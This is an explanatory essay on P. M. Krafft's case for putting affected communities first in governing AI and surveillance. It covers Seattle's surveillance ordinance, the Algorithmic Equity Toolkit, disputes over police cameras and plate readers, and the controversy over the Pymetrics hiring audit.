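# P. M. Krafft on community-led governance of AI and surveillance

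## Krafft's argument for putting affected communities first

P. M. Krafft, who also publishes as Peaks Krafft, is a computational social scientist, a researcher who uses large datasets, online experiments and mathematical models to study how people behave and organise. In papers from 2019 to 2022, nearly all written with Meg Young and Michael Katell, Krafft argued that people harmed by AI and surveillance systems, and the advocates who work with them, should lead in holding the systems to account. Krafft and their co-authors asked civil rights groups in Seattle what would help the groups argue with their city government, while much of the AI ethics research in those years looked for faults in software and technical ways to repair them.

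Krafft completed a PhD in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2017, then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Washington in Seattle, where Young and Katell also worked. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Dr Peaks Krafft* records a senior research fellowship from June 2019 to November 2020. Krafft then led a master's course in "internet equalities" at the University of the Arts London (UAL), which introduced them as an "academic and community organiser". Krafft, Young and Katell ran the Critical Platform Studies Group, a research collective that worked with civil rights organisations on government technology. For a discussion session, Oxford Public Philosophy's *AI, Society, and Social Justice*, Krafft named three efforts they had joined out of concern about surveillance: the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) advocacy for surveillance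 regulation; NoTechForTyrants, which presses universities and state agencies to drop contracts with firms such as the data company Palantir; and Oxford Against Schwarzman, a campaign against the university's acceptance of a gift from the financier Stephen Schwarzman. Krafft is now a lecturer in sociology at Edinburgh. The University of Edinburgh's staff page, *Dr P M Krafft*, describes research on "the genuine and the artificial", which covers gems and museum collections as well as AI, and lists the Critical Platform Studies Group as "previously co-led" by Krafft.

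### The terms of the argument

An automated decision system is software that uses recorded data to make predictions, suggestions or decisions, or to help people make them. One example is a risk score that a judge consults before setting bail. A licence plate reader is another, because its software reads the characters in a camera's picture and checks them against a list of wanted plates. Katell, Dailey and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists*, point out that some plate readers ignore the issuing state, so police could mistake a driver from Arizona for one from Pennsylvania with a similar plate.

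A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups. If a risk score marks 20 of every 100 Black defendants as dangerous and 10 of every 100 white defendants, the ratio of the two rates is 2. A developer who wants parity will adjust the software until the ratio is close to 1. Developers can compare error rates in the same way.

Affected communities are the groups on whom an agency uses a system, or who bear its errors and abuses. They often don't operate the system themselves. For example, a police officer runs face recognition software, and the person in the photograph may not know it exists. Participatory design, which means designing a system with the people who will use it or be affected by it, is a way to include them. The practice grew out of Scandinavian workplace democracy movements, as Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) recount in *Participatory AI Justice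 in HCI*, a review of the field.

### From repairing a system to asking whether to use it

*Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity* (Katell, Young and colleagues, 2020), which Krafft co-wrote, makes the argument in its most compact form. "Situated" is a word from the feminist scholar Donna Haraway, who held that all knowledge comes from somebody's position in the world. An engineer with a test set and a driver whom police have stopped by mistake, for example, know different things about a licence plate reader. The paper draws on the nine authors' experience of making the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, a set of aids for advocates, with civil rights groups in Seattle.

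Krafft begins by observing that many useful interventions are not technical. Vendors seldom open their software to inspection, so residents usually can't fix the code, but they can ask whether anyone has told the operator how often the software errs. The team learned this partly by getting it wrong at first. In January 2019 it planned a tool for policy makers with a checklist of red flags, and the early drafts explained concepts from machine learning. According to Katell and colleagues, the data scientists who advised the project wanted more technical detail, while community organisers found such language overwhelming. In July 2019 the organisers asked for something less technical, and the team refocused the drafts on how agencies use a system and who oversees that use.

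*Toward situated interventions* reports that community organisations got the most value from materials fitted to the laws and habits of one place, whereas software companies prize whatever works everywhere without change. The team's early lists of questions for officials, for example, dealt at some length with privacy and data security. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2021) explain in *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates* that the final list covers both in less detail because Seattle had already had policies on them for four years. An advocate in a city without such policies would want the earlier questions.

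The last step has the widest reach. Describing the harm as "bias" implies that more accurate data would fix it, and people may never ask whether an agency should use the technology at all. Face recognition is the standard example. *Face Mis-ID* (Raz, Bintz et al., 2021), which Krafft co-wrote, cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's test of three commercial systems that classify faces by gender, in which the error rate was 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent for light-skinned men. Suppose a vendor of police face recognition found a similar gap, retrained its software on many more photographs of Black women, and brought the error rate to 1 percent for every group. The system would then be fair as measured by the ratio of error rates. But if police ran 10,000 searches on residents of a heavily policed district and 1,000 on residents of a quiet district of the same size, the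 first district would get 100 wrong results and the second would get 10. Even if the software made no errors, police would still be searching the first district ten times as often.

Katell and colleagues therefore ask whether the benefits of a "perfectly accurate" system would outweigh its "panoptic harms", meaning the harms of living under constant surveillance. Krafft raised a similar concern about the pandemic, one that more accurate infection tracing would not address. In *Our new toolkit poses critical questions about government technologies* (2020), they warned that governments could use coronavirus technologies to enforce criminal or migration law, and that uneven enforcement could fall on marginalised groups.

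Raz and colleagues had trouble following their own advice. They had built an online demonstration in which face recognition confuses one celebrity with another, and they worried it would suggest that accuracy was the goal. So they added a question asking users whether even highly accurate face recognition has a useful role, given its use to watch communities of colour. When they showed the demonstration to panels of activists, much of the reaction they report was still about error. One panellist "didn't think it was this bad". Yet the errors also led people to doubt the use itself, and another panellist said that such mistakes were fine in a toy but unacceptable in a decision. The paper adds that the risk of misidentification helped to bring face recognition into policy debates across the United States, where several cities have banned government use of it. Since talk of bias can lead to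 a ban as well as to a bigger dataset, their warning describes where such talk tends to lead, but not where it always does.

### Objections to participation, and the replies

It is rarely obvious who should speak for a community. The partners in Seattle were the ACLU of Washington; Densho, which preserves the history of the wartime incarceration of Japanese Americans; and the state's Council on American-Islamic Relations. Three panels added activists for racial justice, for immigrants and for formerly incarcerated people. On its page *Our Team*, the ACLU of Washington thanks 29 people for feedback, 21 of whom are listed with an organisation, a university or a public office. Most of these people had practice in speaking up. Katell and colleagues called it an ethical question whether to design for one group, several or all. They sought many views and tried not to fit the toolkit too closely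 to any one group, which is sensible but doesn't give anyone a mandate to speak for a community.

Later research has not solved this. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) observes that work on participatory AI often focuses more on how people take part than on who does. Lupetti and colleagues note that people with low literacy or little time are seldom included. In the strongest projects they reviewed, the researchers often belonged to the community they studied. For example, one study of service workers had a co-author who had spent two years as a barista. That helps with trust, but it doesn't show whether the other baristas agree.

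The Seattle team also faced disagreement within the community. The organisers had "sometimes conflicting priorities", and the team could not satisfy them all. Krafft and colleagues declined to choose between them. They held that it was not their place to advocate a policy in advance, such as a ban on face recognition, and that each group should gather information and reach its own position. This protects communities from researchers who would speak for them. But if one neighbourhood group wants cameras at a bus stop and another wants them gone, the city still has to disappoint one of them, even though both can now ask better questions. Larger schemes face the same problem. Barcelona's Decidim is an online platform through which residents influence city planning. In *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) praise its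 openness but list conflicting interests among its unsolved challenges.

Unequal wealth makes the conflict worse. Katell and colleagues cite environmental review in the United States, which reformers created to protect the public but wealthy neighbourhoods have used to block affordable housing. Reviews of government technology could be misused in the same way, since residents with lawyers and free time will be best able to use the hearings. Katell and colleagues suggested an independent review of benefits as well as risks, but they gave the idea only one sentence, and it needs more development.

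Taking part is also work, and the Seattle project paid its panellists. The ACLU of Washington, a partner in the project, helped to fund it. Paying panellists compensated them for their time, but did less for the advocates who will spend their evenings using the toolkit at public meetings. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025), on a project to build a dataset of the world's dishes, warns that participation demands labour from communities and can leave participants worse off. It recommends "community ambassadors" who mediate between researchers and residents. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger to record who took part and whether their input changed anything, but acknowledges that an organisation might complete the ledger without giving up any power.

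Critics of participation focus most on power. In 1969 the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation on a ladder, from managing dissent at the bottom to citizen control at the top. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places many "participatory" AI schemes on the middle rungs, where officials run surveys and one-off consultations but nobody gains an enforceable right. *The Right to AI* (2025) agrees that communities need real decision-making power, but concedes that medicine and criminal justice may also need technical oversight and legal accountability, which limit what participants can decide.

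Lupetti and colleagues reviewed 26 papers on participatory AI and justice from 2019 to mid-2025 and found four in which researchers and communities worked as true equals. Ten of the 26 mainly offer theory or methods, so a fairer count might be four in sixteen, which is still low for papers selected for their concern with justice. They base their harsher claim, that most participatory AI ends up "performative", on earlier critiques, not on this count.

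The Seattle team replies that its toolkit was never a consultation exercise. In *Team develops 'Algorithmic Equity Toolkit' at Data Science for Social Good program*, Katell told the University of Washington's eScience Institute that the aim was to "arm community members with the knowledge necessary to press public officials". Advocates bring their own questions and judge the answers for themselves. This avoids the problem of token invitations, but it doesn't give advocates a vote, and an official who has no good answer may buy the system anyway. *Participatory AI* (2025) concludes that where designers hold large advantages, communities sometimes need ways to resist a system as well as a part in shaping it. Krafft and colleagues describe a similar commitment to "refusal" among their partners.

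Young's more recent work is aimed at officials, whereas in 2019 the partners in Seattle had steered the project away from them and toward organisers. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) is a guide for government staff who want community input before they adopt an AI system. It follows 18 months of trials at Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, where Young has been project director, according to Tech Policy Press' profile *Meg Young*. Officials who use the guide can consult residents before a purchase, when the city can still easily change its plans. But the officials choose whom to ask and what to do with the answers, although community organisations can adapt the materials for their own evaluations.

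Krafft and colleagues accept most of the objection that their approach is hard to scale. They expected it to take "many years" to reach a full shared understanding with any one community, and they could not find money even to translate the toolkit. They think the toolkit is valuable because it fits its local setting. Scaling has become harder with general-purpose AI models, whose makers want one product to serve every region and use. Lupetti and colleagues think community work cannot match the pace of these companies. AI stand-ins for human participants are a tempting shortcut for some developers, but *Participatory AI* relays a warning that they would defeat the purpose of participation, because a simulated resident does not represent anyone.

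Laws and contracts offer a better way to spread the method, since a city can copy a rule and leave the questions to its own residents. Saxena and colleagues count at least 20 US jurisdictions that had passed surveillance laws on the ACLU's model by 2021. They also describe an Amsterdam procurement strategy, still in testing, that requires vendors to show how they will involve citizens. They favour participatory methods but find "limited evidence" that these methods lead to responsible AI. Part of the problem is that organisers count attendance and diversity, which are easy to record but are poor measures of influence. Boston has kept a more useful record by tracking the changes it made to project plans after public comment.

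## Community oversight in practice: the Seattle law and the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit

Krafft's group worked in Seattle, where residents already had a legal way to influence decisions about police technology. The city first regulated surveillance equipment in 2013, after concerns about drones and waterfront cameras. That law covered only equipment, so it was poorly suited to software. In 2016, the public became concerned that police had acquired Geofeedia and Babel Street, two software tools for monitoring social media. The ACLU of Washington campaigned for a stronger law, and in July 2017 the council passed a surveillance ordinance, which requires agencies to disclose surveillance technologies and seek political approval to use them.

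### From the master list to the council vote

Seattle City Council's *An Ordinance relating to The City of Seattle's acquisition and use of surveillance technologies* (2017) defines surveillance as observing or analysing identifiable people in a way likely to raise concerns about matters such as civil liberties or racial equity. A driver counts as identifiable if someone could learn who they are by combining a number plate with another record, so the law covers plate readers. It exempts body-worn cameras.

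Each department first listed the surveillance technology it already used, and the city's chief technology officer had 90 days to compile a master list. Departments then had to bring at least one of these technologies to the council each month, but could keep using them while they waited. A department needs approval before it buys any new surveillance technology.

For each technology, the department writes a Surveillance Impact Report. The report describes what the technology can do, including foreseeable uses the department isn't proposing, and sets rules for who may see the data and when the department must delete them. The department must also explain how it has considered unequal effects on communities of colour, but it has to supply evidence of benefits only "if available".

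Before asking for approval, the department holds at least one public meeting, takes comments and replies in writing. A standing Community Surveillance Working Group, made up of community representatives, also assesses how the technology would affect civil liberties and racial justice. The 2017 ordinance provided only for a temporary group, which would recommend how the council could use community expertise. The standing group came later.

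The council then votes. If it approves, the department may use the technology only as the impact report describes, and needs another vote for any material change. The ordinance also provides for yearly reviews, by the Inspector General for the police and by the City Auditor for other departments. A resident injured by a violation can ask a court to make the city comply, after giving 90 days' notice. Residents and the working group can advise the council but cannot block a purchase.

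### Harms the ordinance missed

Young, Katell and Krafft (2019), in *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, asked what people who want to regulate algorithms could learn from laws of this kind. They used Seattle's ordinance as their main case and surveyed efforts in five other cities, looking at how the rules describe technologies, involve the public and determine acceptable uses. They found these procedures relevant to algorithms, although nobody had designed them for that purpose. The weakness was that, in what they call notable cases, government employees did not identify a regulated technology as relying on algorithms or machine learning.

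A licence plate reader shows how this could happen. The City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* describes the reader as a high-speed camera system that converts a picture of a plate into letters and numbers. That is accurate, but it leaves out that the software infers the characters from the picture and can get them wrong. Officials who think of the reader as a camera will ask who may look at the pictures, but they are less likely to ask how often it confuses an 8 with a B.

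Two years later, Krafft and colleagues restated the finding more bluntly, writing that the law aimed at unequal effects but did not deal with algorithmic bias. Young and colleagues recommended finer categories in such laws and risk assessments in the reviews. A case study can show that this gap exists but not how many technologies fall into it. New York had similar trouble. Krafft and colleagues recount that the mayor's task force on automated decision systems struggled to decide what counted as one, and that members later published a shadow report complaining that community groups had too small a part.

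### The toolkit

The group created the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit to help residents fill the gap themselves. Krafft, Young and Katell developed it with their three partner organisations from March 2019 to March 2020, and tested drafts with the paid panels of activists. When the partners redirected the project from officials to organisers, the format had to change too. The team had planned a checklist for rating a system as low, medium or high risk. According to the UW eScience Institute, the team decided it could not expect activists who knew little about government technology to make that judgement, so it turned the checklist into questions they could ask officials. This moved the work of finding the answers from residents to the agency.

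The team drafted a new prototype every week that summer. It also surveyed advocates before and after they read a draft, to see whether they understood automated decision systems better and felt more prepared to testify about them. The team didn't have time to meet every organisation in the local coalition, and acknowledged that the groups it did meet had more influence on the result.

The flowchart, one of four parts of the published toolkit, is a sheet of yes-or-no questions for deciding whether a technology is probably an automated decision system. Krafft had earlier favoured the OECD's one-sentence definition of AI, but the flowchart allows for borderline cases, including some uses of Microsoft Excel. Its wording avoids human comparisons, such as whether a system can "see", because they encourage people to think that only humanlike machines count as AI.

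The questionnaire is meant for public hearings and meetings with officials or vendors. Half of it concerns errors, and the rest concerns injustices that can occur when the technology works as intended. Advocates use the worksheet to record what the vendor, the agency and other sources say a system is for, and to compare those stated uses with possible misuses. The system map is a diagram showing how surveillance tools fill the databases that automated systems use, and the developers, agencies and residents involved.

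Suppose an advocate uses the flowchart to classify a licence plate reader on a police car. Does it record input data or respond to them? Yes, it photographs plates. Does it make guesses or suggestions, or help people make them? Yes, it guesses the characters and suggests that a passing car may be wanted. Does it identify things in the data? Yes, it picks out the plate. Does it use other recorded data? Yes, it checks the plate against a list. These answers lead to the result "probably an automated decision system". A traffic camera that only shows engineers live video would probably be classified as only a surveillance tool, unless somebody connected it to software that searches the pictures.

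The advocate can next use the questionnaire to ask what evidence of accuracy exists apart from the manufacturer's claims. Suppose the plate reader scans 10,000 plates and misreads 100. If two of the misread plates happen to match the wanted list, and ten of the cars really are wanted, officers receive about twelve alerts. Two of those, or one in six, point to the wrong driver, even though the vendor can truthfully advertise 99 percent accuracy.

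Another question is how the city trains users to recognise and resolve errors. If officers must compare the photograph with the plate and its issuing state before they act, each of the two false alerts takes a few seconds to dismiss, but without that requirement they may stop two innocent drivers.

The advocate might also ask whether anyone will use the data for anything other than its original purpose. The register gives the purposes as finding stolen or wanted vehicles and enforcing parking rules, but stored plate readings also show where people have been. In June 2024 the council was considering readers for the entire police fleet. ACLU of Washington (2024) objected to the plan to store the readings with Axon, an outside vendor, and warned that they could reach police in states hostile to abortion or gender-affirming care. Axios' *Seattle pauses plate reader surveillance* (2026) reports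 that similar worries, particularly about federal agencies, led lawmakers to pass Washington State's first limits on plate readers in March 2026. Seattle's mayor, Katie Wilson, had the police readers switched off that month, according to West Seattle Blog's *Mayor orders license-plate readers turned off temporarily, and other surveillance decisions* (2026).

Krafft and colleagues tested the finished toolkit once, in June 2020, during a one-hour Zoom meeting that the ACLU of Washington ran for its coalition. The team introduced each part in under a minute. Participants then applied them to a pretrial risk score, Clearview AI's face recognition app or a coronavirus contact tracing app. They found the materials accessible, and most said the questionnaire was very useful for their policy work. Some were surprised at how many technologies the flowchart covered. Two people working on state campaigns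 said the toolkit would inform their lobbying.

Allies of the project made these comments in front of the people who had made the toolkit. The comments are decent evidence that advocates can use the materials with little help. The team did not measure whether anyone later asked an official the questions, or whether an official changed a plan as a result.

The paper ends with a vision of a future of "defiance rather than compliance", which is an odd way to describe the questionnaire. The partners had asked for questions that were "tough but answerable", not ones that would "stump" an official, and the team declined to recommend bans. Krafft and colleagues would reply that they leave the defiance to users, who decide whether an answer is good enough, and the questionnaire does hint that a technology officials can't explain may be unnecessary.

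### What the council did with objections

The council has approved all five groups of technologies that the city's register lists under the ordinance's early reviews, from spotting scopes for reading electricity meters to covert police cameras. These approvals suggest a rubber stamp but don't establish one, because the register lists only adopted reports. It leaves out any technologies that departments gave up before a vote, and it doesn't show how far departments softened their proposals to avoid a fight. The disputes since 2024 are more informative because the objections were public and the council knew about them when it voted.

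In February 2024 the city asked for comments on a pilot with street cameras, microphones that detect and locate gunshots, and a real-time crime centre, where police analysts watch camera feeds alongside other data. Bruce Harrell, then mayor, dropped the gunshot microphones in May. The ACLU of Washington linked the decision to "vigorous opposition" from the public. Sundberg (2024) reports in *Harrell Drops ShotSpotter from Surveillance Expansion, but Privacy Concerns Remain* that Harrell's office instead cited available funding once it had better cost estimates. Both explanations may be true, since an unpopular project is easy to cut, but the decision was at best a partial win for the objectors.

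The council approved the other two technologies, the cameras and the crime centre, in October 2024. The working group had recommended strongly against both and described the public comments as "overwhelmingly negative", according to PubliCola's *City Expands Police Surveillance Despite Overwhelming Opposition, Concerns About Civil Liberties* (2025). The city's Office for Civil Rights had warned that parts of the plan could worsen racial disparities. It also noted that existing research didn't show such systems to be effective against gun violence or human trafficking, the pilot's stated targets, according to The Urbanist, a local news site.

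Eleven months later the council voted seven to two to expand the programme into three more areas. More than 100 people and organisations opposed the expansion at the meeting, and 16 state legislators signed a letter against it, according to Axios' *Seattle expands real-time surveillance tools* (2025). The Office for Civil Rights asked the city to keep footage for 7 to 14 days instead of up to 30. In a letter published by the Seattle Police Department, the police chief argued that the programme could protect public safety, uphold civil rights and improve recourse for victims of crime.

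Councillors considered five amendments and adopted one, according to West Seattle Blog's *City Council votes to expand surveillance-camera network for SPD’s Real-Time Crime Center* (2025). The adopted amendment allows a 60-day pause if there is evidence that immigration authorities are getting the data or could get it. This is a real concession, and Wilson has since promised to shut the cameras down for at least 60 days if the city receives a law enforcement request that it can't legally refuse.

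Wilson, who had campaigned against surveillance, paused a planned expansion of 65 cameras in March 2026 and commissioned an audit from the Policing Project at New York University. The council later gave her wider powers to pause camera programmes, according to The Center Square. Before the audit came out, the City Auditor and the Inspector General, the two offices that the ordinance names for yearly reviews, published reports on the crime centre. *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities* (Sundberg, 2026) summarises their findings that the centre was streaming traffic cameras without authorisation and that federal agencies had access to traffic camera data. The city's own oversight offices found these breaches only after the cameras were running.

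The Policing Project says it prefers regulating police technology to banning it, and Seattle's police chief had sat on its advisory board until that March, as Barnett (2026) reported in *What Is the NYU Policing Project*. This makes its criticism more credible. The auditors called the evidence that such surveillance helps police to solve or prevent crime "thin". The police had credited the crime centre with assisting in 17 homicide cases in 2025 and helping to close 10 of them. But they counted any action by an analyst as assistance, so a case would count even if an analyst had only opened one camera and seen nothing useful. The toolkit's question about independent evidence is designed to reveal this kind of problem, which emerged two years after the first vote.

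The audit also found problems with the AI software that searches footage for objects and clothing. FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026) reports that some of these searches went unlogged, which would make misuse hard to trace. Barnett's *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* (2026) reports that in one test, police searched for a person in a grey shirt and grey trousers, and the software returned a pigeon. The auditors made 19 recommendations but took no position on whether the city should expand the system.

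Wilson restarted the expansion on 10 November 2026, the day after the audit came out. Sundberg (2026), in *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle*, reports that the city plans to adopt many of the audit's recommendations. The announcement left out the most ambitious one, which was to require a warrant before police search recorded footage to track a person's movements. Wilson said the police don't use the system that way, but Barnett's account of the audit describes them doing so. Barnett (2026), in *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help…*, reports that Wilson acknowledged that no controlled experiment supported the cameras. Wilson relied on conversations with officers and on the argument that a short-staffed force needs the help.

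In Seattle, objections have led to delays and conditions, and possibly to the loss of the gunshot microphones, but they have not persuaded the council to refuse a technology that the mayor and police wanted to keep. I would not count this as a failed test of Krafft's central claim, because the working group did not lead the process. It is stronger evidence against advisory bodies whose advice a council can ignore. In the council's defence, it answers to all of Seattle's voters, including people who want cameras on their street but didn't go to city hall to say so. One city also can't settle what surveillance ordinances achieve. About 300 communities have real-time crime centres, and we would learn more by comparing those that have such laws with those that don't.

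### Consulting residents earlier

One difficulty in Seattle is that by the time residents comment, a department has usually chosen a technology and written a long report in its favour. The 2026 Data & Society toolkit for government staff recommends asking for public input earlier, when an agency is still defining the problem, and again when it is gathering information from vendors. At that stage residents can still suggest a solution that doesn't involve AI.

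Staff hold two sessions with each community group. The first is a 90-minute introduction to AI, and the second is mostly an hour-long discussion of the system under consideration. The guide's budget covers interpreters, childcare, gift cards for participants and a fee for the community organisation. The slides are also available in Spanish, whereas Krafft's team could not afford translation. Data & Society's method is easier on residents, who don't have to find out about a hearing and prepare for it alone.

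Data & Society's approach also depends much more on the goodwill of officials than Krafft's questionnaire does. An advocate can take the questionnaire to a hearing whether or not the police department wants to hear from them, while Data & Society's sessions take place only if an agency decides to hold them. Better listening would not have been enough in 2024, when the city went ahead despite having the working group's advice and the public's comments in writing. Data & Society recommends that agencies publish a report on each consultation and share it with the communities that took part. A city could go further and require the council to give written reasons whenever it overrules those communities.

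## The dispute with technical and company-funded AI ethics

An advocate who takes Krafft's questionnaire to a public meeting can learn only what officials know and are willing to share. Many AI ethics researchers instead measure how a system treats different groups, publish the results in a standard form and, if the company agrees, inspect its code. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) attacked company-funded work of this kind at the field's leading venue, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Their main example was an audit of a hiring tool, paid for by the tool's maker, Pymetrics.

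### The case for working with companies

Measurements can persuade people who would dismiss a personal story. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) notes that witnesses before the US Congress have cited Buolamwini and Gebru's error rates for face classification software. Many developers also now publish model cards, short documents that report what a model is for and how well it performs. Some practitioners compare them to nutrition labels.

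An audit with the company's help can go further than one without it, because the auditors see the system before it harms anyone. In a white paper, Pymetrics (2023) argues that a company can correct a biased algorithm more easily than a biased interviewer, and compares an audit to the safety tests on a new car. This is a sales pitch, but it has a point, because human recruiters discriminate too, and nobody can rerun a recruiter's decisions on different data to find out why.

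Pymetrics asks job applicants to play about a dozen short online games, which record traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, 50 to 100 of the employer's best workers play the same games, and Pymetrics trains a model to pick out applicants who play similarly. Before releasing the model, Pymetrics runs it on the stored games of more than 10,000 earlier players who gave their race and sex, and compares how often it would recommend members of each group. If the gap is too wide, Pymetrics retrains the model, and if no version passes, it releases none. Rejected applicants don't see how the model was trained or tested.

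### The four-fifths rule

Pymetrics took its definition of "too wide" from guidelines that US agencies issued in 1978. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, a hiring procedure has an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group if that group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the rate for the most-selected group. If an employer selects 50 of 100 applicants in one group and 41 of 100 in another, the ratio is 0.82 and the tool passes, but if only 39 are selected from the second group, the ratio is 0.78 and it fails.

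Such a small difference could be luck, so Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, also require statistical significance, which they set at a test score of at least 1.96. With 100 applicants in each group, selecting 50 from one and 39 from the other gives a score of about 1.6, which is too low. With 1,000 in each group, selecting 500 and 390 gives a score of almost 5, which meets the threshold.

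The rule leaves out a lot, including disparities that appear only when race and sex are considered together. Suppose a tool selects 50 percent of white men, white women and Black men, but 35 percent of Black women. If the four groups are the same size, the tool selects 42.5 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.85. The ratio of women to men is also 0.85. The tool passes both tests, yet it selects Black women at 0.7 times the rate of everyone else.

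The ratio also doesn't show whether a tool finds good workers. An employer who chose among thousands of applicants by tossing a coin would almost certainly pass. And an average over many jobs can hide segregation. In an example from Bommasani and colleagues, a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still look even overall.

### What the auditors checked

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe an audit by a Northeastern University team, to whom Pymetrics opened its code in summer 2020. The team found that the code calculated the four-fifths ratio correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also considered how a dishonest client might cheat, for example by inventing employees, and tested this by manipulating the training data, but could not get a biased model past the check.

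The auditors found that nothing in the software stopped a Pymetrics data scientist from skipping the check and releasing a biased model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. They also noticed that some groups had more missing game data than others, and that Pymetrics replaced missing values with the median for all players. In tests that no outsider could have run, they tried several other ways of filling in the missing values, and the model still passed at the thresholds Pymetrics uses.

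The auditors concluded that Pymetrics had passed, but they described the audit's limits at length. They had agreed with the company beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or the categories it covers, and not to test combinations of those categories, such as Black women. They also did not examine the company's yearly checks on models already in use, or whether the games predict performance at work, a question they said was beyond their competence as computer scientists.

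### The charge of corporate capture

Young and colleagues see the audit as a case of corporate capture, in which companies shape the questions and conclusions of the researchers who study them. Their best-known comparison, which draws on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, is with cigarette makers, who paid for research on other possible causes of cancer, such as heredity. The scientists could do this work honestly and without instructions. Industry lawyers then cited it as independent evidence that the link between smoking and lung disease was uncertain, which helped delay regulation.

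Drug research is the closer parallel. Young and colleagues cite a review by Sergio Sismondo, who found that company funding makes published results more favourable to the sponsor, even though sponsored trials can be rigorous. Companies can produce this effect by choosing which trials to publish and how to interpret them. In two studies of medical society meetings, every industry-sponsored contribution favoured its sponsor.

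These comparisons justify suspicion, but they don't measure the problem in AI. Medical researchers can compare many company-funded trials with many funded by others. Young and colleagues examine one audit in detail and add facts about the FAccT conference. In 2021, for example, its sponsors included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charitable foundations. At least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology firms when Young and colleagues wrote.

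They object more specifically to the Pymetrics audit. The company funded Wilson's team and limited what the team would examine. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive, who was listed last, a position computer scientists often reserve for the senior author. Wilson sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. FAccT hid the authors' names from reviewers and did not yet require full funding disclosure at the review stage, so the reviewers may not have known who funded the work.

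Young and colleagues also object that Wilson and colleagues tested whether the software met the legal standard, but not whether it would shift power further toward employers. In the United States, a worker who alleges discrimination has to prove it, usually against an employer with more money and better lawyers. A tool certified as fair may help the employer defend itself.

### The auditors' defence

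Wilson and colleagues had anticipated much of the criticism about money. Pymetrics gave the university a grant instead of paying the auditors fees, and paid it in full before they delivered their findings. The auditors kept their tests secret from the company. They could publish unfavourable results after giving Pymetrics 30 days to fix a problem, and they had the final say over the text. They posted the contract and budget online. Wilson's page *Algorithm Audits* also describes the project. The paper states that the company's staff contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results. The four Northeastern researchers, including Wilson and Mislove, also published a separate report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, under their names alone.

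They also had a reason for taking the money. If only unpaid audits count as objective, people without a salary or a grant can't become auditors, and universities will rely on unpaid graduate students. Krafft's own group accepted money from the ACLU of Washington, which had a stake in the result. An objection to funders with such a stake would apply to an advocacy group as well as to a vendor, although the advocacy group has no product to sell.

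The safeguards prevented Pymetrics from suppressing a bad result, but the company had already ruled out some of the questions most likely to produce one. The auditors defend these limits on the grounds that the standard came from regulators, and that an employer who chose a less accurate model to meet some other standard might face a lawsuit. Those reasons explain why a company would want the limits, but they don't oblige researchers to accept them.

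The word "independent" was also a problem. Wilson and colleagues use it in their abstract, but they explain in the paper that their "cooperative" audit doesn't meet the usual definition of an external audit because they had privileged access. Young and colleagues add that Pymetrics advertised its product as "independently audited" and exploited the paper's acceptance at FAccT in its marketing and lobbying. But the company post they cite for the advertising is dated 13 May 2020, before the audit began and ten months before the conference, so it isn't evidence that Pymetrics used the acceptance.

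Young and colleagues establish a conflict of interest but do not identify an error in the audit, and they concede that auditors working under other arrangements might have reached the same conclusion. Their claim that the team would probably not have submitted an unfavourable paper is plausible but untested. They also disclose that Young had been an intern at Microsoft Research and that they knew the founder of a company that competed with Pymetrics.

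### What happened to real applicants

Better evidence about the tool became available four years later. Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, made between December 2018 and December 2022, and agreed that it could not edit or veto their research. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the passing threshold.

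Bommasani and colleagues then looked at each position separately, as the US guidelines do for hiring. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants for them at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

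This doesn't contradict the audit. Wilson and colleagues verified a test that Pymetrics ran on earlier players before release, whereas Bommasani and colleagues studied the people who applied. A model can pass with earlier players and still fail with applicants. Wilson and colleagues knew this and counted on the company's later checks to catch such failures, but they did not audit those checks. So the new results support Young and colleagues' concern about scope much better than anything in their own paper does. The results also support working with companies, since nobody could have found the disparities without Pymetrics' records.

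Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues also could not tell which applicants would have done the job well.

The standard itself has also become a political target. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US government, concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule adopt an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Justice Department argued that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its interpretive rules in the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), a lawyers' analysis in Daily Report, points out that employers could still be liable for disparate impact without the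 guidelines.

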